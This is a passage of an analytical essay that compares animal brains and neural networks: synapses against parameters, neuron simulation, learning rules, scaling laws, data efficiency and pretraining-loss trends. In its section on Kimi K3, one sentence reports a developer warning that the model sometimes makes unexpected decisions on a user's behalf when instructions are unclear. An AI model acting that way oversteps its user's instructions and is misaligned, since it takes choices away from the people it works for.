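A more informative comparison is how much computing an animal and a network each need to do the same task. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tried this in 2021 to check Cotra's claim about bees and posted the result under the name guicost.

For the bees, Shor used an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A honey bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture. It then flew into a second chamber, from which it could see four more pictures, each beside a tube. The tube beside the picture identical to the sample led to sugar water. Each bee received about 80 rewards over three days of training.

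In the hardest test, bees saw four new pictures, one each of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. They had to choose the one of the same kind as the sample, though none was identical to it. Bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had done no better at finding identical pictures, so Shor suspects that the main difficulty was seeing the pictures. From where the bees chose, each picture probably covered only about 20 by 20 points of their vision. The bees also received sugar for correct choices during the test, so they may have learned some of the categories then.

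The closest match among artificial networks was a 2019 image classifier by Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues. Given one labelled 32-by-32-pixel picture from each of five categories, it sorted new pictures with 72.8% accuracy. Shor estimates that the bees' 60% accuracy with four options is equivalent to about 55% with five. The network was therefore more accurate, although its pictures were probably easier to tell apart.

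Shor estimated that the network needed about 2 × 10⁷ operations per picture. The estimate for the bee applies Carlsmith's figures for human neurons to a brain with a billion synapses and a million neurons:

- synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 operations = 3 × 10⁹ operations per second
- decisions to fire: 10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁰ operations per second

Shor counted only a third of the total, to represent the mushroom bodies, and assumed that a bee takes five seconds to choose. This gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per picture, a thousand times as many as the network uses.

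The factor of 1,000 is very uncertain. Carlsmith gives a range for each figure Shor used, and the factor would run from about 17 with all the lowest values to about 90,000 with all the highest. The five seconds are a guess. More than three-quarters of the bee's operations come from determining whether neurons fire, so the result depends more on an assumption about what each neuron does than on the number of synapses.

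Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection. The network only classifies pictures, while bees also use their eyes to judge distance and detect movement, and can probably recognise a wider variety of images. A bee may also recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else anyway. Shah guessed that allowing for these differences would reduce the factor by about 50, so a transformative model would need 20 times less computing power than a human brain.

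The objection seems right, and the correction could be even larger. In a similar comparison for humans, Carlsmith assumed that classifying images uses between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex. If the same shares applied to a bee's mushroom bodies, the factor of 1,000 would fall to between 3 and 100.

The comparison also counts the computing needed to classify a picture but not to learn how. Lee's network had trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures from other categories. The bees had practised only matching identical pictures, and they went on to match pictures by category without being taught to. Shor notes that bees seem to need far fewer examples, though they may start with relevant knowledge from evolution or from life outside the maze.

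Shor concluded that the result broadly supports Cotra's method, because a factor of 1,000 is not large compared with the uncertainty about brains. Applying that factor directly to Carlsmith's range for the human brain implies that a transformative model would need between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴ operations per second. K3's 10¹³ is within this range, but many values would be, because the range spans four powers of ten.

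### Rank and ability in 2026

K3 can do many things that no cat or dog can. Kimi reports that K3 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and that this compiler matched or beat a widely used one on several tests. K3 also spent 48 hours designing and checking a small computer chip without human help. It took about two hours to reproduce astrophysics calculations that would take an experienced researcher one or two weeks.

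The network's rank and its mathematical ability are an equally odd match. The model card lists a score of 94% on MathVision, a test of competition problems with diagrams, while people in the original study averaged about 69%. On this evidence, a network with 2% as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses is better than most people at competition mathematics.

K3's rank between a cat and a dog also doesn't predict what it does badly. K3 scored only 23% on ZeroBench, a set of difficult questions about images, even with five attempts at each question. ZeroBench consists of questions that earlier models had failed, so low scores are no surprise, but K3 used the same parameters for both tests. Kimi also warns that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear.

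In robot control, the ranking fails in both directions. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues built a racing drone that beat three human champions. The network that steered it had two small layers and less than a thousandth of a bee's synapse count, though a separate network found the gates in the camera image. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence trained a network of 3.3 billion parameters, about three times a bee's synapse count, to control robot arms that folded laundry and cleared tables. Robots have improved since then, but a bee can fly for kilometres, land on a swaying flower, handle its parts and find the way home. Some of the bee's advantage comes from its body, because engineers can't yet match its muscles and sensors at that size. A robot's failures therefore don't all come from its network.

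The version of GPT-2 that Frank trained on conversations with children is an even closer match in size to an animal brain. It has 124 million parameters, and a fruit fly's brain has about 130 million synapses. The two rank almost equally, but the model predicts English words, while the fly walks, flies and courts a mate. They have almost no abilities in common because they learned from different experience and the fly inherited much of its wiring.

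Parameter counts are an unreliable guide to ability even among language models, because they don't reflect how much training each model received. In 2022 Google DeepMind compared two of its own models, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion. Chinchilla had been trained on more than four times as much text, and it scored about 67% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

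Among the open models that Li tested, parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in knowledge of obscure facts. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the total count predicted this knowledge better than the active count did, although Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the active counts varied too little for a fair comparison. Parameter count accounted for only 52% of the variation in scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning. Scores on that test also rose by about two percentage points a month among models of the same size, as developers found better ways to design and train them.

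We therefore can't predict what a network will be able to do by matching its parameter count to an animal's synapse count. Part of the reason may be that one parameter is not equivalent to one synapse. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that backpropagation stores more in each connection than the brain's way of learning does. But no single conversion ratio could fix the ranking. If one parameter counted as 100 synapses, K3 would move from between a cat and a dog to above a human, and it would still fail most of ZeroBench. The fly and GPT-2 would also still differ in almost everything they can do.

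K3's size is more useful as evidence in its own right. It shows, without converting synapses into parameters, that 2.8 trillion parameters are enough for the software and mathematics K3 can do. This is a tighter upper bound on the parameters needed for these tasks than the human brain provides, since even Dewey's most favourable conversion puts a whole brain at 3.6 trillion.

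## How much one synapse is worth in network parameters

Kimi K3's size is already measured in parameters, but any bound taken from a brain depends on k, the number of parameters that can do the work of one synapse. People often set k to 1 for convenience. Dewey's range of 0.02 to 200 is wide because a synapse could be equivalent to more or less than one parameter for several unrelated reasons. Memory is the easiest of these to compare, since researchers have estimated the capacity of both synapses and parameters in bits.

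### What a synapse can store

A synapse stores information in its strength, so its capacity depends on how many different strengths the brain can set reliably. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimates this from anatomy. Many synapses sit on a spine, a small outgrowth of a dendrite, and a stronger synapse has a larger spine head. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same signals and belong to the same cell, so learning should give them the same strength. Any difference in the size of their spine heads shows how imprecisely the brain sets that strength.

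The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found ten such pairs there and seven more in tissue from two other rats. The spine heads in a typical pair were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of about 8% of their average volume. Across the block, the largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The team then asked how many sizes would fit into this range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Each size must then be about 17% larger than the one before:

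log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

The figure depends on the statistical method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the block and got 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. They note that adding one very large spine from another data set would raise the count from 26 to 39 with the old method, but only from 24 to 25 with the new one. Capacity also varies between regions. In the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* reports five sizes, or about 2 bits.

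Estimates for the cortex are lower than 4.7 bits. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, gathered measurements from several mammals, including humans, and found that a spine's volume or surface area encodes two to three bits. Their method measures how much spines vary, whether or not learning caused the variation.

Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, examined 160 connections in mouse visual cortex in which one neuron made two synapses on another. Each synapse seemed to be either small or large, with further variation around those two sizes. The two synapses in a connection were usually both small or both large, but the further variation in one was unrelated to that in the other. If learning sets only what the two synapses share, a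 synapse's size stores at most one bit. Dorkenwald and colleagues call their argument that synapses have two states tentative, and the pattern disappeared when they included axons from unidentified cells.

A brain can also store information in the pattern of which neurons connect. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a connection to one of n possible partners can hold at most log₂ n bits. With 1,000 possible partners, that is about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength holds. But genes and chance probably determine many of these connections, and some don't last. In the sensory cortex of rodents, up to 15% of spines turn over each day, according to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*.

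### What a parameter can store

A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values, but a trained network uses little of this precision for memory. To measure how much, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained small language models on random strings of tokens. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits, so a 64-token string contained 704 bits. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits it takes to encode the string using the model's predictions. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised.

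As the team added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the 3.6-bit figure to a model with trillions is an extrapolation.

Other tests give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarises more of their results. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits, and models trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 stored only about 1 bit. In a network with 32 experts, capacity fell by a factor of 1.3, although the network used less than a tenth of its parameters at a time. This supports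 comparing synapses with total parameters rather than active ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter when networks memorised random labels, so capacity depends heavily on what a network memorises.

On storage alone, a synapse is worth between 0.3 parameters (1 bit per synapse against 3.6 per parameter) and 2.4 parameters (4.7 bits against 2). This probably overstates the synapse's worth, because the 4.7 bits are based on the number of strengths a synapse could have, much as a parameter's 16 bits are based on the number of values it could have. The 3.6 bits are a measure of how much a whole network memorised per parameter, and nobody has made that measurement on a network of living synapses.

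The brain seems to store far less than its synapses could hold. At 4.7 bits each, the neocortex's 165 trillion synapses would hold about 97 terabytes. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses the same method to estimate 59 to 590 terabytes for the whole brain. Byrnes's generous upper limit for what an adult brain stores was 100 gigabytes, about a thousandth of the neocortical figure. Skills and perception may account for some of the difference, but many synapses may also hold much the same information.

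Storage matters more for obscure facts than for reasoning, and Li found no clear sign that newer models store more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Bits per parameter may therefore limit how many facts a network can store while being a poor guide to how well it can solve problems.

### Imitating a single neuron

A synapse could be worth more than a parameter because a real neuron does more with its inputs than an artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate a real neuron.

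They used a detailed simulation of a large neuron from rat cortex rather than a living cell. The simulation included the shape of the neuron's dendrites and the channels that carry current through its membrane. They sent random spikes to its synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained networks to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input.

One artificial unit was enough for a textbook neuron that adds its inputs and fires at a threshold. The detailed cell took seven layers with 128 channels each, where a channel is a unit that the network reapplies every millisecond. A commenter under guicost's comparison of bees and networks quotes the version published in 2021 as giving five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the size at about 600 to 900 artificial neurons.

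Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already active. They make a synapse's effect depend on its neighbours' activity and on the order in which signals arrive. When the team removed the NMDA currents, a single layer of 128 units imitated the cell about equally well.

If every number in the imitation counts as a parameter and each channel takes in the last ten milliseconds, the imitation needs about 1,400 parameters per synapse. The first layer needs 128 × 10 = 1,280 for every synapse. The connections between the seven layers need another 6 × 128 × 128 × 10 ≈ 1 million for the whole cell, or about 140 per synapse in a neuron with 7,000 synapses.

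But a neuron doesn't learn most of these numbers. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning could change only the input layer of such a network, because the later layers describe fixed properties of the cell. Even in the input layer, most of a synapse's 1,280 numbers presumably describe where it sits on the dendrite and how signals spread from there. Cells of the same type could share much of this description. A thousand cell types with a million shared numbers each would add only a billion parameters to the entire brain. The genome must rely on sharing too, because it is far too small to describe every neuron separately. Cells of the same type couldn't share the whole description, because their dendrites grow into different shapes.

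Sharing saves parameters but not computation. Running a million connections every millisecond for each cortical neuron would take more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, over 10,000 times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough for the whole brain. So if this detail matters, it raises the computing power a network needs more than the number of parameters it must store.

The imitation probably overstates a neuron's useful computation, because predicting every spike is harder than doing whatever job the spikes do. Similarly, a network that reproduced the voltage in every wire of a pocket calculator would be far larger than one that could add. Imitation in the other direction is just as misleading. guicost notes that people use a few quadrillion times as much computation to add numbers as a desktop computer does, but this doesn't make the desktop a quadrillion times more intelligent.

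The random input also means the simulated cell wasn't doing anything useful. Beniaguev and colleagues regard the size of their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might perform as well and their training might not have found it. ELSC leaves open which of the cell's capabilities the brain uses. Sensitivity to the order of signals could well be useful, for example in detecting movement, so it would be rash to assume the extra computation is useless.

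### Reuse, speed and copying

A parameter can be worth more than a synapse because a network uses it in many places. A language model applies the same parameters at every position in a text, so what it has learned about a phrase applies equally well wherever the phrase appears. Image networks often slide one small filter across the whole picture. If a filter with 25 parameters is applied at 10,000 positions, a brain might need 250,000 synapses to do the same work, because a synapse can process only the signals that reach it.

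The saving is largest for vision and touch, where many similar signals arrive at once. It is probably much smaller for language, because people hear or read words one after another and the same synapses can process each word in turn. A language model can also apply the same parameters to a whole page at once.

Hardware speed adds to this. Olin-Ammentorp gives an average of 0.7 spikes per second for neurons in the human brain. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can read 3.3 terabytes from its memory each second, so it can go through all the parameters of a 10-billion-parameter model, at one byte each, about 330 times a second. That is nearly 500 times as often as an average neuron fires. On problems that divide into steps, a fast network can make up for small size by passing its intermediate results through the same parameters again, but running it faster doesn't add knowledge it lacks.

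A company can also copy a trained network's parameters exactly and run thousands of identical networks, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning. Copying doesn't reduce the number of parameters a single network needs, so it has no effect on k. But it spreads the cost of training over all the copies, which makes it worthwhile to train a network on far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime.

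### Wiring, energy and noise

Long nerve fibres take up space, so most cortical connections are local, and a message between distant neurons may have to pass through others. Some synapses may do little except relay such messages. In an artificial network, a connection between any two units in neighbouring layers takes one parameter, wherever the units are. Chips do have to move parameters from memory to the processor, though, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that memory often limits language models more than arithmetic does.

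Energy limits what each synapse can do. Larger spines produce larger currents, which use more energy, and they also take up more room. Karbowski and Urban argue that these demands for energy and space limit the average size of a spine, and therefore how much information spines can hold. A brain can't use much more than its 20 watts, whereas the owner of a data centre can buy more electricity.

This doesn't mean that brains are less efficient. A brain runs on 20 watts, so at 200 spoken words a minute it uses 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models on recent chips use less energy per word, but only by processing many requests together, so that the chip loads each parameter once and applies it to all of them. The brain also uses its 6 joules for seeing, breathing and everything else it does while a person talks.

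Noise may be the most important of the three. A spike that reaches a synapse often releases no chemical signal at all. If the chance of release is p, the number of spikes needed to average out the randomness to a relative error of c is

n = (1 − p) / (p × c²).

With p = 0.2 and the 8.3% precision that Bartol and colleagues found in spine sizes, n is about 580. At one spike per second, reading the synapse's strength that precisely would take nearly ten minutes, whereas a computer can read a parameter exactly every time. The brain can save time by averaging over several synapses that carry the same signal, but averaging over ten reduces the random error only about threefold (√10 ≈ 3.2).

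Some of this noise may be useful. Bartol and colleagues compare it to dropout, in which engineers randomly disable parts of a network during training so that it doesn't fit its examples too closely. But engineers can turn dropout off after training, and a brain has no obvious way to turn off its noise.

### Senses, movement and the body

A commenter on guicost's comparison suspected that evolution would have given bees far fewer neurons if they only had to classify pictures. The same reasoning applies to people, whose brains also have to control fingers, keep the body upright and process sight and sound. A system whose input is text needs little of this.

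It is unclear how much of the cortex such a system could do without. The occipital lobe has about 13% of the neocortex's synapses, and other areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement would add to that, so Byrnes's guess that half of the brain's computation is dispensable seems possible for the cortex. However, these areas may also have other functions, since the visual cortex responds to Braille and speech in people blind from birth. Even if half the cortex were dispensable, the estimate would only halve.

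### A range for the human cortex

These considerations fit into one formula:

parameters = S × f × (m + d) / r

S is the number of synapses, and f is the share of the cortex that a thinking machine needs. For each synapse, m parameters match its memory and d more cover computation inside the neuron. Because of noise, wiring and the lack of reuse, it takes r synapses to match one parameter.

| | Low | Middle | High |
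|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the neocortex (S) | 165 trillion | 165 trillion | 165 trillion |
| Share needed (f) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameters to match a synapse's memory (m) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Parameters for computation inside the neuron (d) | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Synapses per parameter (r) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Result | 2.5 trillion parameters | 44 trillion parameters | 230 quadrillion parameters |

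The middle value of m is based on 3 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter. The values of r are guesses, because nobody has measured how many synapses one exact, reusable parameter could replace. The low case could be even lower, but reuse saves the most parameters in the sensory areas, which that case already mostly excludes.

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are slightly above the low result. If the low assumptions are right, some existing networks are already large enough to do what the human cortex does, and any remaining gap in ability comes from their design or training. On the middle assumptions, K3 has about one-sixteenth as many parameters as the cortex's equivalent, though a better design might match the cortex with fewer parameters than that equivalent.

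The high result is more than 90,000 times the low one. The share of the cortex accounts for a factor of 2, memory for 8 and the number of synapses per parameter for 10. The remaining factor of almost 600 comes from d, so the result depends most on whether a network needs separate parameters to imitate the inside of every neuron. If neurons can share those parameters, or if the brain's abilities don't depend on that much detail, the high result falls to about 400 trillion. That is a more reasonable upper figure for the cortex, but it isn't a guaranteed bound, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's internal computation the brain uses.

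## Learning rules and the exchange between size and data

The number of parameters needed to replace a synapse depends partly on how well each kind of connection learns. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which neurons probably can't run. Backpropagation may be a better learning rule than the brain's, since artificial networks hold a great deal of knowledge in few connections. But people learn from far less data than these networks do, which suggests that the brain also has an advantage.

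### Backpropagation in a network with four connections

Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each connection contributed to it. Take a network with one input, one output and two units, A and B, in between. The input is 1, and its connections to A and B both have strength 1. A's connection to the output has strength 2 and B's has strength −1. Each unit multiplies what it receives by the strength of the connection, so the output is

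(1 × 1 × 2) + (1 × 1 × −1) = 1.

Suppose the right answer is 3, so the output is 2 too low. The corrections then follow in three steps:

1. For each connection into the output, multiply the error by the activity of the unit it comes from. This gives 2 × 1 = 2 for both.
2. Send the error back through the same connections. A receives 2 × 2 = 4 and B receives 2 × −1 = −2, because more activity in A would raise the output and more activity in B would lower it.
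3. For each connection from the input, multiply the result of step 2 by the input. This gives 4 for A and −2 for B.

The program adds a tenth of each correction to the strength of the corresponding connection. The strengths of the connections from the input become 1.4 and 0.8, those to the output become 2.2 and −0.8, and the output rises to 2.44. This one round cuts the error from 2 to 0.56. Training a language model repeats this process with billions of connections and also accounts for each unit's nonlinear response.

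The great advantage of backpropagation is that it needs relatively little computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, counts the backward pass as twice the computation of the forward pass. Correcting every connection therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the network once. Testing a small change to each connection separately would take billions of runs.

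Step 2 is the hardest for a neuron. The correction to B's incoming synapse depends on the strength of its outgoing synapse, which is on another cell, and spikes travel along an axon in only one direction. Many fibres run back from later areas of the brain to earlier ones, but these are separate connections, and no known mechanism keeps their strengths equal to those of the forward ones. Backpropagation also needs error signals that can be positive or negative and don't disturb the activity they are correcting, whereas neurons use spikes for all their signals.

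### Rules that neurons could follow

In a 2020 review, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues argued that the brain could use its feedback fibres to approximate backpropagation. Feedback would nudge each neuron towards the activity that would have given a better result. In the example, it would push A's activity up slightly and B's down. A synapse on either cell would then need only the difference between that cell's activity before and after the nudge.

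The feedback connections don't have to match the strengths of the forward connections exactly. In 2016 Lillicrap's group gave the feedback connections fixed random strengths, and the networks still learned, because the forward connections changed until the random feedback became useful. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and similar ones, which did well on handwritten digits, fell far behind backpropagation on a large collection of photographs. Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly closed that gap in 2019 by adjusting the feedback connections during training too.

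Backpropagation changes the connections first, and the units' activity changes as a result. In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed that neurons instead first settle into the activity that fits the right answer, and that the connections then change to make that activity more likely next time. They call this prospective configuration.

In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon, but an injured ear stops it hearing the water. Backpropagation weakens connections that both expectations share, so the bear also becomes less likely to expect the smell of salmon. With prospective configuration, other connections compensate in the same step, and the bear still expects the smell. In simulations, the method learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as having few examples or seeing them one at a time. However, the networks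 were small, and running the method on a computer takes extra time because the activity has to settle.

Gwern says that every proposed biological rule has done worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well. This understates Song's results but seems right for large networks. Nobody knows whether the brain uses any of these rules, so we can't use their scores to judge the brain's own rule.

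### Hinton's inference

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, suspects that it is better than whatever learning method the brain uses. In a 2023 television interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he compared the largest chatbots, with about a trillion connections, to the human brain, with about 100 trillion. The chatbots know far more than any person, so Hinton inferred that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

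This would follow if the two had been given the same material, but they had not. A 20-year-old has heard and read at most about 435 million words. At one bit per letter, or about six bits per word, that is

435 million × 6 bits ≈ 2.6 billion bits ≈ 330 megabytes.

At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters can memorise about 450 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the amount of language one person encounters. Even a perfect learning rule could not extract a chatbot's knowledge from that language. People also use their synapses to see, move and remember their own lives, which a count of facts leaves out.

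Part of Hinton's point still holds. Backpropagation has been shown to store knowledge from a great deal of text in few connections, and nobody has shown that the brain's learning rule could do the same if a person read for thousands of lifetimes. But a learning rule can be measured by knowledge gained per word as well as per connection, and people are far ahead per word, since Qwen3 was trained on at least 60,000 times as many words as a 20-year-old has encountered.

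A learner can do well on one measure and badly on the other because storing an example is different from generalising from it. Gwern notes that large language models often memorise whole pages after one reading, which almost no person can do, so they don't seem to waste examples by failing to store them. Children can choose what to learn about, which a model in ordinary training cannot, and this could help them. But Gwern doubts that it explains much, since children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

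### Many connections or much data

A learner with a fixed budget of computation can spend it on more connections or on more data. For a network that uses all its parameters for every token, training takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Running the network takes two operations per parameter and the backward pass takes four.

At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years. The table compares this with two language models. The person's token count comes from Frank's upper bound of 435 million words, and the calculation for Qwen3 uses its 22 billion active parameters.

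| Learner | Connections | Tokens of language | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged 20 | 165 trillion | 580 million | 6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| Largest Qwen3 model (2025) | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The person has about 2,400 times as many connections as Chinchilla but took in about 1/2,400 as many tokens. The exact match is luck, because Carlsmith's central range for the person runs from 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and most of those had nothing to do with language. Still, the table shows how differently brains and networks divide similar amounts of computation between size and data.

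It doesn't show that equal budgets produce equal ability. Chinchilla could recall more facts than a typical 20-year-old but was much worse at working through an unfamiliar problem.

Gwern finds it increasingly plausible that people learn with less total computation than networks, as well as less data. That is probably true when the comparison is with the largest training runs, which take about 10²⁶ operations, or about 160 times the central figure for a 20-year-old. But the computation needed to train networks is falling. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese system, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic's training run took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which is about half of what GPT-3 took and a quarter of the 20-year-old's total.

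Today's models are also trained on more text than their level of performance requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing error on a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model billions of times can save money by making it smaller and training it for longer. According to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much data for their size as Chinchilla's ratio recommends. Some of the data gap between people and networks therefore results from a business decision. A larger network could reach the same performance with less text, but only up to a point.

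### What the loss formula predicts

The Chinchilla paper's formula shows where that point might be. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the model's loss is the average over every token in a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in six would have a loss of ln 6 ≈ 1.8.

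After training more than 400 models, the team fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the text that no model could predict. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. With unlimited parameters the second term disappears. For the 130 million tokens in 100 million words, this leaves

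1.69 + 410.7 / (1.3 × 10⁸)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 2.20 = 3.89.

For 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a large model in 2024, it leaves

1.69 + 410.7 / (1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 = 1.77.

A loss of 3.89 is equivalent to choosing among 49 equally likely tokens each time, and a loss of 1.77 to choosing among six. A network with as many parameters as the neocortex has synapses would do almost as well as an infinitely large one, since its finite size adds only 0.006 to the loss. So under this training method, adding parameters can't make up for having only as much data as a child gets.

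The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the same loss for an infinitely large network trained on about 320 billion. Unlimited size therefore cuts the text needed by a factor of about four, but the network would still need some 2,500 times as much as a child hears.

These are long extrapolations, since the team trained its models on at least 5 billion tokens and 130 million is far below that. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the original data well, but its predictions get worse the further they go beyond the computing budgets used to fit it. The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted them on another collection and got a best size of 70 billion parameters, where the original constants give 40 billion for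 the same budget.

More important, the formula assumes that a network sees each token only once, and its exponents describe one way of training. The Chinchilla paper calls for methods that raise them. If a method raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.5 without changing the other constants, the loss added by having only 130 million tokens would fall from 2.20 to 0.04. Nobody has such a method, but the example shows how much the prediction depends on the learning rule.

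A high loss also doesn't prove a lack of intelligence. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people, who are much better at most other tasks. Much of a model's loss comes from names, dates and turns of phrase that a person can ignore. The formula is therefore good evidence that ordinary training on as much data as a child gets produces a poor predictor of text, but weaker evidence that it can't produce a good reasoner.

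### Getting more from the same text

Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while they could collect more. Computing power is now growing faster than the supply of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how developers should train a model when the amount of text is fixed but computing power is unlimited.

Repeating the text many times or enlarging the network eventually makes predictions worse, because the network memorises its examples. The team prevented this with much stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameter values and so makes memorising harder. Loss then kept falling as the networks grew, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowered it further. With 200 million tokens, the two methods together should eventually reach a loss that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. On mathematical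 text used in a later stage of training, they reduced the amount of text needed by a factor of 17.5.

Two hundred million tokens is about 150 million words, which is close to the amount a child receives. The result shows that extra parameters and computation can replace more text than the Chinchilla formula allows. But the 5.17 figure is extrapolated from smaller networks to unlimited size, and it is small compared with the factor of thousands between the amount of language current models train on and the amount children receive.

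The finished network can also be smaller than the ones that learned from the data. When the team trained a single network to imitate the group, it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging at an eighth of the size. A learner may therefore need more connections to acquire an ability than to keep it, which would make the size of a trained network a poor guide to the size needed to learn from little data.

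Better text also helps. Patel and Han trained small networks using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. The Chinchilla formula treats all tokens alike, so it would not account for an advantage that children get from hearing language suited to what they already know.

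### The faster fall in loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which labs usually keep secret. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own projects. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes training a language model as building a better compressor of text, and argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

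Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

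The acceleration could mean that OpenAI found better learning methods, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation that fits the timing well. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then applied the research accumulated in that time and much more computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable through later stages of training. He adds that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the curve, and that the test set was small.

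Anthropic's loss has been falling too, according to the company's own curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Neither Anthropic's curve nor OpenAI's shows whether networks now need less text. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Comparing the models with children would also require the number of training tokens for each point.

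### Gwern's proposal

Gwern thinks that brains generalise well from little data because they are very large relative to the amount they have to learn, and that artificial networks could do the same with a different kind of training. The idea starts from an effect called grokking, in which a small network learning arithmetic first memorises every training example and fails on new ones. If training continues long after that, with a penalty on large parameter values, the network sometimes starts to solve new problems because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general method.

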